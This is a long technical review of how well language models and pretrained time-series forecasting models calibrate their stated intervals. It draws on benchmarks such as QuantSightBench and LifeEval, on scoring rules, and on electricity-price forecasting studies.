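With β = 0.65, the theory predicts coverage of 59%, 62% and 64% for GPT-4o-mini at the three levels. Observed coverage was 63%, 59% and 64%, about as close as one can expect from 500 questions, but a constant 62% fits slightly better. Levels from 90% to 99% are too close together to test the theory, because it predicts only a small rise in coverage between them.

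Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, provide a better test, because they requested intervals at levels as low as 60%. (Overprecision is psychologists' term for being too sure that an estimate is accurate.) They gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini almost 7,000 questions with numerical answers, from datasets on finance, medicine and general knowledge, and asked each question five times at each level. These are GPT-4o-mini's coverage figures, with the last column showing what the tunnel theory predicts at 60% if β is set to match the 95% result:

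| Questions | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | Predicted at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 68.9% | 68.0% | 68.1% | 68.2% | 67.1% | 42% |
| Medicine | 60.4% | 59.8% | 60.6% | 60.4% | 60.3% | 38% |
| Finance | 17.0% | 16.1% | 18.3% | 19.0% | 21.1% | 13% |

The theory fails for general knowledge and medicine, where coverage did not fall as the requested level dropped from 95% to 60%. It also can't explain coverage above the requested level, since β is at most 1. For example, when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o-mini's 60% intervals on general knowledge contained the answer 81% of the time.

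Two features of the study may have made coverage look flatter than it really is. First, the prompt, as printed in the paper's appendix, gives the wrong formula for the probability beyond each end of the interval. For a 60% interval, the formula puts 70% on each side instead of 20%. The prompt also specifies the overall confidence level, so its instructions may have conflicted. Second, many of the questions have exact answers that require calculation. If the model makes a serious mistake, a somewhat wider interval around its result won't contain the answer.

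GPT-4o-mini gave wider intervals for harder subjects, but hardly changed them in response to the percentage in the prompt. Relative to the size of the numbers, its intervals were widest for finance, where it was wrong most often, and narrowest for general knowledge.

The tunnel theory also implies a remedy, which is to ask the same question many times. If each answer reflects a different random slice of the distribution, many answers together should reveal the whole distribution. Epstein and colleagues prove that, under the theory's assumptions, the α/2 quantile of the lower ends and the 1 − α/2 quantile of the upper ends approach the correct values as the number of repetitions grows, whatever β is.

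Bahaj and colleagues did something similar when they joined three of GPT-4o-mini's answers to the same question, taking the lowest lower end and the highest upper end. The theory makes a definite prediction for this. Three slices placed at random in the available space of 1 − β will on average be spread over half of it, so the joined interval should have coverage of (1 − β)/2 + β(1 − α). At the 95% level:

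| Questions | One answer | Three joined, predicted | Three joined, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 67% | 82% | 76% |
| Medicine | 60% | 79% | 71% |
| Finance | 21% | 60% | 36% |

Asking again helped, but much less than it would have if each answer came from an independent random slice of a correct distribution. This is probably because repeated answers share mistakes, as the closely related load forecasts did in Weron's comparison. Having the model review its own answers didn't help. When Bahaj and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini three of its earlier intervals and asked it to propose a better one, coverage on general knowledge fell from 68% to 59%.

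### Fixing the range and asking for the probability

*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* proposes a similar theory of human judgment, in which a person relies on a small number of samples from memory or imagination. A few samples rarely include the extremes, so an interval built from them is too narrow. But the same samples give a fair estimate of how much probability lies inside an interval that someone else has chosen. This fits experiments in which people were strongly overconfident about intervals they produced themselves, but only slightly overconfident, or not at all, about intervals the experimenters gave them.

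LifeEval, the age-at-death test by Michael and colleagues, uses this second approach with language models, since the prompt, not the model, sets the width of the range.

This design also allows a more precise check, because the researchers know the correct probability for every answer. For someone who has reached a given age, the chance of dying at age i is the chance of surviving to i multiplied by the chance of dying at that age after reaching it, and US life tables contain both. Adding up these chances for every age in the range gives the probability that the model should have stated. In FermiEval, each answer is only a hit or a miss, so it takes hundreds of questions to estimate coverage to within a few percentage points.

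The earlier figures from LifeEval were averages over all 11 models. They hide a large difference between reasoning models and ordinary chat models:

| | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated probability | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average true probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of stated and true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |

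The average probability stated by Claude 3 Haiku, the worst of the chat models, was 79.8%, when the true figure was 53.0%. Its overconfidence rose by almost exactly one point for every point of added difficulty, so its stated probability hardly depended on how wide the range was. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, overconfidence rose by only 0.05 points per point of difficulty.

Some models may have memorized the life tables. Michael and colleagues used another language model to check the written reasoning for signs of this. There was strong evidence in about 71% of responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in only one of 751 responses from Claude Sonnet 3.7. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was also well calibrated, with an average estimate of 53.1% against a true 54.5%, so memorized tables can't explain all of the reasoning models' success.

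More importantly, the two tests differ in where the uncertainty comes from. In LifeEval, it comes from variation among people, which is well documented, so a model can do well by using the known spread of lifespans. A Fermi question, such as the weight of ants, has one fixed answer, and the uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's own information. Data on how much lifespans vary doesn't help a model judge how wrong its estimate might be on such a question.

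A third option is to ask for an entire distribution. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) had models choose a type of distribution and its parameters for each of 178 statistics, such as the average weight of US adults with certain medical conditions. It compared each model's CRPS with the CRPS of a distribution calculated from just five randomly drawn data points. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 1% worse than this baseline for company finance, 17% worse for health and 142% worse for jobs and salaries. CRPS also penalizes inaccurate estimates, so these figures don't measure overconfidence alone. But the paper also found that the models' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy.

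Whether a model appears overconfident depends on how it is asked. When Bahaj and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for 95% intervals, it was overconfident on all three of their question sets. When they asked for 60% intervals, it was underconfident on general knowledge, about right on medicine and still overconfident on finance. In LifeEval, models were overconfident about narrow ranges and underconfident about wide ones. Across these results, models link width and probability too weakly. They barely change the width when asked for a different probability, and they change the stated probability too little when given a different width, though reasoning models do much better at the latter.

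These studies used different models and different questions, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from the way of asking. A direct test would show a model its own 90% intervals in new conversations and ask how likely each is to contain the answer. A user with no record of past answers can do the same for a single question. If the model then gives 70%, its two answers are incompatible, and the user has good reason not to rely on the 90%.

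## QuantSightBench and forecasts of quantities in the news

FermiEval's questions already had fixed answers, but people also ask AI systems about numbers that nobody can know yet, such as next year's inflation rate. A range for such a number has to allow for future events as well as gaps in the model's information. In April 2026, Jeremy Qin and Maksym Andriushchenko released *QuantSightBench* to test such ranges. A software pipeline generated its 1,000 questions from news articles. About a quarter of them concern business, finance and technology, and the rest cover subjects from politics to sport. One question was by how many million ounces silver demand would exceed supply in 2025 (the answer was 117.6).

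The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, and all 11 models had training data that ended before September 2025. Each model gave 90% intervals in three settings. It saw either the question alone, the question with a little background, or the question with a search tool for about 320,000 news articles from January to August 2025. These are the results with search for eight of the models:

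| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

All 11 models fell short of 90% by far more than chance could explain. Small differences between models, however, may be due to chance. If only one of two models' intervals contains the answer on 20% of the questions, the standard error of the gap between the models is about 1.4 points. Grok 4's lead of 1.1 points over GPT-5.4 is smaller than that, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 2.7 points over Grok 4 is borderline.

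Some of the questions may be lookups rather than forecasts. One of the paper's three examples asks how much annual climate finance rich countries had agreed to provide by 2035, a figure governments set at $300 billion in November 2024. Another asks for the confirmed death toll of an Air India crash in June 2025, which was public within weeks. A model that finds the published figure will almost certainly give an interval that contains it. If many questions are like these, coverage on the real forecasts is probably lower than the coverage shown in the table.

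### The log interval score

An average of ordinary interval scores over 1,000 unrelated questions would depend mostly on the largest quantities, as average pinball loss does. Suppose a model gives a 90% interval of 200 to 250 for the deaths in an accident, and the answer is 260. It scores 50 + 20 × 10 = 250. If it gives 20 to 25 million for a country's annual visitors and the answer is 26 million, it scores 25 million, although the two forecasts are equally good in relative terms.

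Qin and Andriushchenko therefore take logarithms of both bounds and the answer first. For an interval from l to u and an answer y:

score = ln(u / l) if the answer is inside the interval

score = ln(u / l) + (2/α) × ln(l / y) if the answer is below it

score = ln(u / l) + (2/α) × ln(y / u) if the answer is above it

Only ratios matter now. Both example forecasts score ln(250/200) + 20 × ln(260/250), or about 1.01. The rule is still proper.

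With search, GPT-5.4 averaged 7.32 and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 7.00 (lower is better). A forecaster whose ranges always contained the answer, but whose upper bounds were 1,100 times the lower ones, would also score 7.0. A few enormous misses could account for much of the models' averages. If the answer is 5,000,000 and a model mistakenly replies in millions, with a range from 4 to 6, it scores about 273. Twenty-seven such errors in 1,000 questions would be enough to produce GPT-5.4's whole average. Reporting the median score as well would show whether a few large misses are raising the averages.

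The paper gives no rule for zero or negative values, which have no logarithm. If the true answer is zero, any range with positive bounds gets an infinite penalty. A lower bound of zero also makes the width infinite, although "0 to 5" is a sensible range for the number of hurricanes that reach a coast. A model could write 0.1 or 0.001 instead of zero, but the choice between them is arbitrary and changes the score by 4.6.

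A tester can avoid the problem by asking only about quantities that have to be positive. The tester has to exclude questions based on what they ask, because dropping those whose answers turned out to be zero would select questions by outcome. The tester can also replace ln(y) with ln(y + √(y² + 1)), which is defined for every real number and behaves like a logarithm for large positive ones. The score is still proper, but it depends on the units, so the tester has to fix those in advance.

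Small misses also score badly when the true value is just above zero. If a model gives a range of 0.5% to 1.5% for a rate that turns out to be 0.2%, it misses by only 0.3 percentage points but scores 19.4. Several models had poor scores for answers between 0 and 1. Qin and Andriushchenko attribute this to difficulty in reasoning about proportions, but the logarithm in the score may also contribute.

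### Search, reasoning effort and the named level

Background information generally improved the intervals, and search improved them further, mostly for open models such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2. GPT-5.1 did not benefit from search. It reached 76% to 78% with background alone at medium or high reasoning effort, compared with 74.6% with search.

Search can also make errors larger. Hobor and colleagues gave models web search for up to 100 of their questions about population statistics, and the median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers had computed these statistics from raw data, and no published source states them directly, so a search may have turned up similar but wrong figures. News articles are more likely to contain information directly relevant to a coming event. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang,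 Wang and Deng (2026) found that search improved the Brier score of all eight models they tested, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. However, their test turns quantities into yes-or-no questions, such as whether UK growth will exceed 0.6%, so it gives no coverage figures for these newer models.

Reasoning effort had mixed effects on the coverage of QuantSightBench's 90% intervals, here with background but no search:

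| Effort | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 77.1% | 65.4% | 69.9% | 63.1% |
| Medium | 78.4% | 69.7% | 71.4% | not tested |
| High | 76.0% | 72.6% | 72.7% | 65.0% |

Only Claude Opus 4.5's gain of seven points is clearly larger than sampling error. Hobor and colleagues found that more effort didn't significantly raise coverage, but missing answers complicate the comparison. At low effort, Gemini 3 Pro failed to give a usable answer to 21.5% of their questions, and the ones it did answer were easier than average. Missing answers could also affect QuantSightBench. The paper gives Claude Opus 4.5's coverage at high effort as 72.55%, which can't be a share of exactly 1,000 answers, so either some answers are missing or the figure averages several runs.

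When the prompt asked for an interval without saying "90%", GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% and its average score worsened from 7.32 to 11.44. Claude Opus 4.6's coverage fell from 73.6% to 67.0%. An interval without a stated probability can't be miscalibrated, although Qin and Andriushchenko describe the unlabeled intervals as less calibrated. A range that contains the answer two times in three is fine if the reader knows that. The worse score has a similar explanation, because it is calculated as if the range were a 90% interval, which the prompt didn't ask for. Users are better off naming the level, and treating an unlabeled range from these models as having roughly a one-in-three chance of missing.

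### Comparing scores at different levels

Qin and Andriushchenko also asked three models for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals. Coverage fell short of the stated level each time, and the shortfall grew as the level rose. But the log interval score improved at higher levels for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. The paper attributes this improvement to suitably wider intervals.

Interval scores at different levels aren't comparable. Suppose the logarithm of the answer follows a normal distribution, and one forecaster knows its spread exactly while another believes the spread is half as large. Their expected scores, in units of the true standard deviation, are:

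| Level | Perfect forecaster | Overconfident forecaster | Overconfident, with the 90% penalty at every level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.5 | 4.4 | 7.6 |
| 90% | 4.1 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 95% | 4.7 | 8.9 | 5.4 |

As the level rises, the penalty factor, 2/α, grows from 10 to 20 to 40, so the perfect forecaster's score gets worse even though the forecasts are equally good. An improving score is therefore surprising, unless the test used the 90% penalty throughout. In that case, the last column shows that the overconfident forecaster's score does improve, but only because its "95%" interval is closer to a correct 90% interval. A fair comparison would set each model's score against that of a reference forecast at the same level.

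### The forecaster's dilemma

QuantSightBench also groups its results by the size of the true answer. For answers between 1 and 10, coverage was above 80% for most models. For answers above 100,000, it was below 65% for most models and below 50% for several. The paper concludes that models have trouble with scale, but grouping by the true answer can make even a perfect forecaster look bad at the extremes, as with the British power prices picked for being high.

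If 1,000 quantities are each equally likely to end up anywhere between 0 and 100, and nothing else is known about them, the correct 90% interval for each is 5 to 95. About 50 of them will end up above 95, and coverage in that group will be zero. A tester who groups the quantities by forecast rather than by outcome will find a single group with coverage of about 90%.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) tested how much judging forecasts only on extreme outcomes favors someone who always predicts extremes. In the simulation, a third of the variance in outcomes is predictable and the rest is noise. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part, and the "extremist" always adds 2.5 to the perfect forecast.

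| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Ignores the predictable part | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist forecaster does by far the worst overall but the best on the highest outcomes. In the same simulation, the perfect forecaster's 90% intervals would contain just under half of those outcomes.

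On the highest 5%, the extremist also had the best CRPS, at 0.79 against 0.96 for the perfect forecaster. Like a tail-weighted pinball loss, a CRPS with weights on its thresholds avoids the problem:

weighted CRPS = ∫ w(x) × (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx

If w is 1 above a high threshold and 0 below it, the score still includes every forecast, even false alarms. The perfect forecaster then scores 0.018 and the extremist 0.575.

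*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) gives an example from supermarket sales. If a product sold nothing on a given day, its forecast can only be wrong by being too high, because a forecast of average sales cannot be negative, so these errors are not evidence of bias. To check for bias, a manager should take all the products with a forecast of five sales and see whether they sold five on average.

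Some comparisons by Hobor and colleagues have the same flaw. On questions about American health, they counted how often a model's estimate was closer to the truth than a constant guess of 50%. The models' estimates were closer 97.5% of the time when the true figure was below 20%, but only 57.8% of the time when it was above 50%. A model that always answered 18% would be closer every time in the first case and never in the second. The medians over all these questions are a better sign of bias, at 18.0% for the models' estimates and 40.3% for the true figures.

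More recently, in *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek V4 Pro to predict how planned changes to machine-learning experiments would affect the results. Its 80% intervals contained 45.8% to 53.5% of the outcomes, depending on the information in the prompt. They contained only 24.4% to 30.8% of the larger true effects. The model was overconfident overall, but the figures for larger effects exaggerate the problem, because even good intervals miss large effects more often.

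The dilemma probably explains little of QuantSightBench's drop. Lerch and colleagues found that the effect is strong when outcomes are hard to predict, but here the rough size of an answer is usually clear from the question. Suppose answers typically vary by a factor of 100 from question to question, while a perfect forecaster's uncertainty about each one is a factor of about 1.6. That forecaster would still have coverage of almost 90% for the largest tenth of answers. Even with uncertainty of a factor of ten, coverage would be roughly 82%, well above what the models achieved.

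Other explanations fit better. Confusing thousands with millions mostly affects large answers, and a short range of whole numbers easily covers a small count. Sorting by the models' own median estimates would be a fairer test of whether they have trouble with large quantities.

Dividing by the true answer also distorts a more favorable finding. Qin and Andriushchenko report that models give wider intervals when their estimates are less accurate, but they divide both the width and the error by the true answer. Suppose a model estimates 200, with a range of 100 to 300, for two questions whose answers are 50 and 400. The relative width is 4 for the first question and 0.5 for the second, and the relative error is 3 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The model appears to give a wider interval where its error is larger, though it gave the same interval both times.

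Sorting forecasts by the number of searches is safer, because that number is known before the outcome. Coverage fell from about 86% for forecasts made after one search to 65% after five. Harder questions probably led to more searching, so this doesn't show that searching lowers coverage, but users can still treat a high number of searches as a warning sign.

### Market returns and simple baselines

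*FinBench* (Ghosh and Devarakonda, July 2026) proposes a similar test for share prices. At 9:30, 12:30 and 15:30, a model receives only the information available by then. It gives the probability that a share will be higher at 15:55 and an 80% interval for the return. Returns can be negative, so the test uses the ordinary interval score without taking the logarithm of the return again.

So far there is only a pilot, with 33 forecasts for Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia on 15 January 2025. It used older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The paper reports coverage of 0.81 to 0.83 for models that made three forecasts each. With three forecasts, coverage can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, so these figures can't be the share of outcomes that fell inside the intervals.

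The baselines for forecasting the direction of the price are a coin flip, the recent frequency of price rises, and a momentum rule. GPT-4o's morning forecasts had a Brier score of 0.106, against 0.25 for the coin flip. This is weak evidence of skill because the forecasts cover only one day and three stocks, all of large technology companies whose prices often move together.

The pilot has no baseline for the intervals. A simple one would be the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles of past returns over the same part of the day. If returns follow a normal distribution, a correct 80% interval has an expected score of 3.5 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 1.2%, this baseline would score 0.042, the same as GPT-4o's morning score, so that score alone doesn't show that the model improved on the baseline.

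GPT-4o's score was also 0.042 at 15:30, when 25 minutes remained instead of 385. If price changes are independent and equally variable throughout the day, their spread grows with the square root of time. The later intervals should then be about a quarter as wide, and the baseline would score around 0.011. Real markets are less regular, but a forecaster who just allowed for the shorter time would probably have done much better than GPT-4o.

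### Models released since

Several later tests asked newer models for 80% intervals. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) simulated a food delivery company in New York and had AI agents forecast its figures from a database of 235 tables. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the registered plans for economics studies, nearly all randomized trials, and asked them to predict the effects. The studies' results became public only after the models' training data ended, and the models couldn't search the web.

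| Date | Source | Models | Coverage of 80% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | Tomitsuka and colleagues | 14 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.8% over 4,553 forecasts |
| October 2026 | Ning and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45.8% to 53.5% |
| November 2026 | Vivalt | GPT-5.1 | 65.3% |
| November 2026 | Vivalt | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra | 74.7% to 82.9% |

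The tasks and available tools differ between these rows, so the rows don't form a ranking. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, an August survey (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), avoids leaderboards across papers, partly because benchmark papers often leave out how they set up their agents.

Narrow ranges may not be the only cause of the low coverage in the delivery company test. Tomitsuka and colleagues report that models often analyzed the wrong quantity, and a range around the wrong quantity will usually miss even if its width reflects the model's uncertainty. In one task, forecasting May's figure required finding a payment rule in the data, so repeating April's $1.44 million was off by $1.41 million. Still, on 32 series the models' intervals contained the outcome 44.7% of the time, compared with 66% for intervals around a forecast of no change.

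Vivalt's results are the main evidence against the view that language models are always overconfident about quantities. For the five newer models, coverage was statistically consistent with 80%. Wider intervals also went with larger errors, and Vivalt measured both without dividing by the true answer. The evidence is weaker than 1,459 independent questions would provide, because the questions come from only 36 papers and intervals for results from the same trial tend to miss together. GPT-6 Astra's coverage figure comes from 21 papers. If each paper counts as one independent case, the standard error is almost 9 points, so a true coverage of 70% would be hard to tell from 80%.

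The task may also have made the uncertainty easier to judge. Part of the difference between a forecast and a trial's reported effect is sampling noise, which a model can estimate from the planned number of participants. This noise made up 39% of GPT-6 Astra's squared error where Vivalt could separate it out. News questions seldom provide comparable information for estimating uncertainty.

Two models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, appear in both this test and QuantSightBench. GPT-5.1's coverage was about 15 points below the stated level in each. Claude Opus 4.6's was 16 points below on the news questions, but at most about 5 points below on the economics trials. Since both tests used the same model, a newer model can't explain its better calibration in the later one. A conformal adjustment learned from the trials would leave its intervals for news questions far too narrow.

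## Large pretrained models that forecast electricity

A language model that gives a 90% interval writes the two bounds as text. Chronos from Amazon, TimesFM from Google and Moirai from Salesforce are also pretrained, but they take a series of past numbers, such as a town's hourly demand, and return quantiles or a whole distribution for each coming hour. Their record helps show whether language models give narrow ranges because large models are overconfident in general or because they are asked for a range in words.

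### How these models learn to state a range

Developers pretrain these models on time series from many fields. Moirai's collection has about 28 billion observations, according to *Assessing the Performance-Efficiency Trade-off of Foundation Models in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting* (Lettner, Hagenmeyer and colleagues, 2026). At each training step, the model typically receives part of one series and outputs nine quantiles, from 0.1 to 0.9, for each of the next values. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the pinball loss between those quantiles and the values that followed. After pretraining, a user can supply the recent history of a new series and get quantiles without further training, which researchers call zero-shot forecasting.

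The first versions of Moirai output the parameters of a distribution, and training raised the probability they gave to the actual outcomes. The first Chronos sorted values into bins, treated each bin as a token and learned to predict the next token, as a language model does. Newer versions of both output quantiles and train on pinball loss.

Pinball loss is lowest at the true quantile, so training on it pushes the model toward calibration. Language models also train on a proper scoring rule, but it scores their predictions of text. If a document contains the words "36 to 49 MW", the loss depends on how well the model predicted those words, not on whether demand fell inside the range.

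### Calibration across many kinds of data

*Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested five pretrained models on six datasets: product reviews, shop sales, blood glucose, heart rate, crime and patents. It measured calibration error as the gap between each quantile's level and the share of outcomes below that quantile, averaged over nine quantiles. The pretrained models' error was generally close to 5 percentage points or below, except on patents, where every method did badly. The models showed no general tendency toward overconfidence or underconfidence. Moirai 2.0 and YingLong had been trained on the shop sales data, but as far as the researchers know, the other datasets were new to all five models.

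The two baselines, ARIMA (a standard statistical method) and N-BEATS (a neural network trained on each dataset), had larger errors because their intervals were too wide. ARIMA was also worse calibrated than the pretrained models on artificial series that it should be able to forecast perfectly, so it may not have been set up as well as it could be.

Adler and colleagues think training on pinball loss probably explains why these models avoid the overconfidence common in text and image models. But one of their experiments suggests that pinball loss isn't essential. When they gave each model new output layers, those that produced a flexible distribution were about as well calibrated as those that produced quantiles. Developers normally train distribution layers on the probability of the actual outcome, which is also a proper scoring rule. Layers restricted to a bell curve gave intervals that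 were too wide.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports a larger test, of 14 models on 55 dataset configurations, with less favorable results. The table gives the calibration error in percentage points for eight of the models, first with all forecast steps pooled and then as the average of the errors at each step.

| Model | Training loss | Pooled error | Error by step |
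|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | Pinball | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Chronos-Bolt-Base | Pinball | 5.1 | 8.0 |
| Moirai-Base (first version) | Probability of the outcome | 5.4 | 8.3 |
| TabPFN-TS | Probability of the outcome's bin | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| Chronos-2 | Pinball | 6.4 | 9.2 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Pinball | 7.4 | 10.1 |
| Chronos-T5-Base (first version) | Probability of the outcome's bin | 10.2 | 12.4 |
| Sundial-Base | Flow matching, which trains it to generate sample paths | 14.7 | 16.8 |

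Pooling hides errors because intervals that are too narrow at one step can offset intervals that are too wide at another. Sundial's 80% intervals contained only 40% of outcomes, as bad as many of the ranges that language models write. Training loss alone doesn't explain the ranking, since models trained on pinball loss have average deviations from 5.0 to 7.4 points. For comparison, the 2006 Danish wind farm forecasts, whose intervals came from the farm's own past errors, had average deviations below 1 point, although over a longer record.

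Forecasting far ahead is a separate cause of overconfidence. Many models can forecast only a limited number of steps at once. To go further, Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM add their own central forecast to the history as if it had been observed, then forecast the next block. This discards the uncertainty about the first block.

Suppose a value moves up or down at random each hour, and a model forecasts it in blocks of 64 hours. The spread of the outcome grows with the square root of the number of hours. At hour 65 the true spread is about 8 times that of a single hour, but the model has just started a new block, so its forecast has the spread of a single hour. Its 90% interval will contain the outcome 16% of the time. By hour 128 coverage recovers to 76%. Electricity demand follows a daily pattern and drifts less than this, but Adler and colleagues found that every model that forecast in blocks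 was overconfident over long horizons, even with methods that carry some of the uncertainty from one block to the next.

### Tests on load, wind, solar and prices

The same weakness may explain a result in *Probabilistic Low-Voltage Peak Load Forecasting with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), which forecast electricity demand on local power lines four days ahead in 15-minute steps, or 384 values at a time. The baseline was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and used past demand as input. The figures are medians, and the pinball loss combines the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles.

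| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals | Interval width (kW) | Pinball loss (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 89.75% | 16.33 | 0.5545 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 62.38% | 8.84 | 0.8805 |
| XGBoost | | | 0.6268 |

Chronos-Bolt was slightly better calibrated than Chronos-2 in the 14-model test, which covered only short horizons and quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9. A pretrained model that is well calibrated in one test may therefore not be at other horizons or more extreme quantiles.

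*Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) found that, in day-ahead forecasts of solar, wind and load, Chronos was the best calibrated and a conventional deep-learning model was overconfident. But good calibration doesn't require a large pretrained model. In the *FETS Benchmark* (2026), which covers energy data, recalibrated 80% intervals from XGBoost and another tree method had median coverage of 78% and 79%. Recalibration also lowered XGBoost's CRPS by 16% and barely changed the accuracy of its single-value forecasts.

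Electricity prices are harder to forecast because they depend on tomorrow's weather and demand as well as past prices. Lettner and colleagues forecast German day-ahead prices for 2024. Their baseline treated the prices at the same hour on the previous 28 days as equally likely outcomes and had a CRPS of 19.90. Zero-shot Moirai and Chronos models scored between 15.76 and 17.70, with calibration errors of 4.7 to 7.6 points. The only electricity prices that Lettner and colleagues identify in either model's pretraining data are Spanish prices in the Chronos data, so the German test prices were probably new to both models.

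A network with about 115,000 parameters, trained on neighboring markets and no German prices, did better, with a CRPS of 13.54 and a calibration error of 6.1 points. Training a mid-sized Moirai on those neighboring markets barely changed its CRPS (16.63 before, 16.49 after) but raised its calibration error from 4.7 to 13.6 points.

Pretrained models are more likely to have seen older test sets during training. Pan and Ezzat (2026), in *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting*, tested four pretrained models on the price track of the 2014 competition. The best, Toto 1.0, would have come eighth, though that ranking rests on only twelve scored days. On prices from 2025, which are less likely to have been in any training data, Toto fell well behind the leaders, with an average pinball loss of about 1.96, no better than ARIMA's. Pan and Ezzat say several factors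 could explain the drop, but that it shows why tests should guard against overlap with training data.

Chronos-2 had the lowest loss of any single model on the 2025 prices, at 1.631, but only when it received data such as demand and fuel prices. Without that data, its loss was 1.866. A specialized statistical model had a loss of 1.664, and averaging its forecasts with those of Chronos-2 lowered the loss to 1.541.

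The longest test covers five years of prices in Germany, Poland and Spain. Lipiecki and Weron (2026), in *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage*, also simulated a trader who charges a 1 MWh battery in one hour and discharges it later the same day. The trader can accept any price, or can set limits from the forecast's quantiles. With the cautious limits in the table, the trader pays no more than the 0.8 quantile when buying and accepts no less than the 0.2 quantile when selling. These are the German results for 2021 to 2025:

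| Forecaster | CRPS (€/MWh) | Profit without limits | Profit with cautious limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 9.15 | €131,919 | €90,787 |
| Specialized neural network | 10.70 | €130,434 | €95,842 |
| Chronos-2 | 11.80 | €129,689 | €93,867 |
| Specialized linear model | 12.23 | €128,843 | €83,471 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 14.26 | €124,305 | €77,542 |
| Moirai-2 | 16.20 | €121,823 | €82,566 |

TabPFN-3, a pretrained model for tables of data, had the best CRPS in all three countries. Its developers trained it only on artificial data, so the test prices can't have been in its training data. Lipiecki and Weron couldn't rule out that overlap for models trained partly on real series. Moirai-2 came last in Germany, partly because it can't use forecasts of demand and renewable output.

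Moirai-2's CRPS was 77% higher than TabPFN-3's, but its profit without price limits was only 8% lower. A trader who accepts any price mainly needs to know which hours will be cheap or expensive, so the width of the forecast hardly matters. With cautious limits the quantiles do matter, and the specialized network earned the most despite its worse CRPS. TimesFM-2.5 earned exactly the same amount when the limits required the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles as when they required 0.1 and 0.9. It outputs only nine quantiles, from 0.1 to 0.9, so the simulation presumably used the nearest ones. A user whose errors have very unequal costs would have the same problem, because the model may not output the quantile they need.

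### Better intervals and battery profits in Ireland

In *Conformal Prediction for Electricity Price Forecasting*, O'Connor, Bahloul and colleagues (2025) asked whether correcting the intervals of ordinary forecasting models brings in more money. They used Irish prices from 2019 to 2022 and four models, including a random forest and gradient boosting. They forecast the next 24 hourly prices in the day-ahead market and the next eight hours of prices in the balancing market, where the grid operator evens out supply and demand close to real time.

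The researchers compared quantile regression with three conformal methods. Split conformal adjustment, which FermiEval also used, calculates one margin from past errors. EnbPI fits many models to resampled data and takes the margin from their errors. SPCI uses the most recent errors to predict how large the next one is likely to be, and updates that prediction as prices come in. The researchers also averaged the quantiles from quantile regression, EnbPI and SPCI.

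In the day-ahead market, the 80% intervals from quantile regression covered less than 80% of outcomes with all four models, and the conformal methods consistently came closer to 80%. In the balancing market, nearly all the conformal intervals reached 80% coverage. The interval scores below are averages for random forest and gradient boosting, the two models used for trading. The profits are averages over two battery strategies, one that makes a single trade per period and one that makes many.

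| Method | Day-ahead score | Day-ahead profit | Balancing score | Balancing profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression | 31.8 | €19,131 | 110.9 | €9,873 |
| Split conformal | 30.6 | €16,821 | 114.8 | €4,952 |
| EnbPI | 32.5 | €18,869 | 111.5 | €9,725 |
| SPCI | 31.5 | €19,059 | 118.4 | €10,044 |
| Average of three methods | 29.9 | €19,430 | 111.3 | €10,574 |

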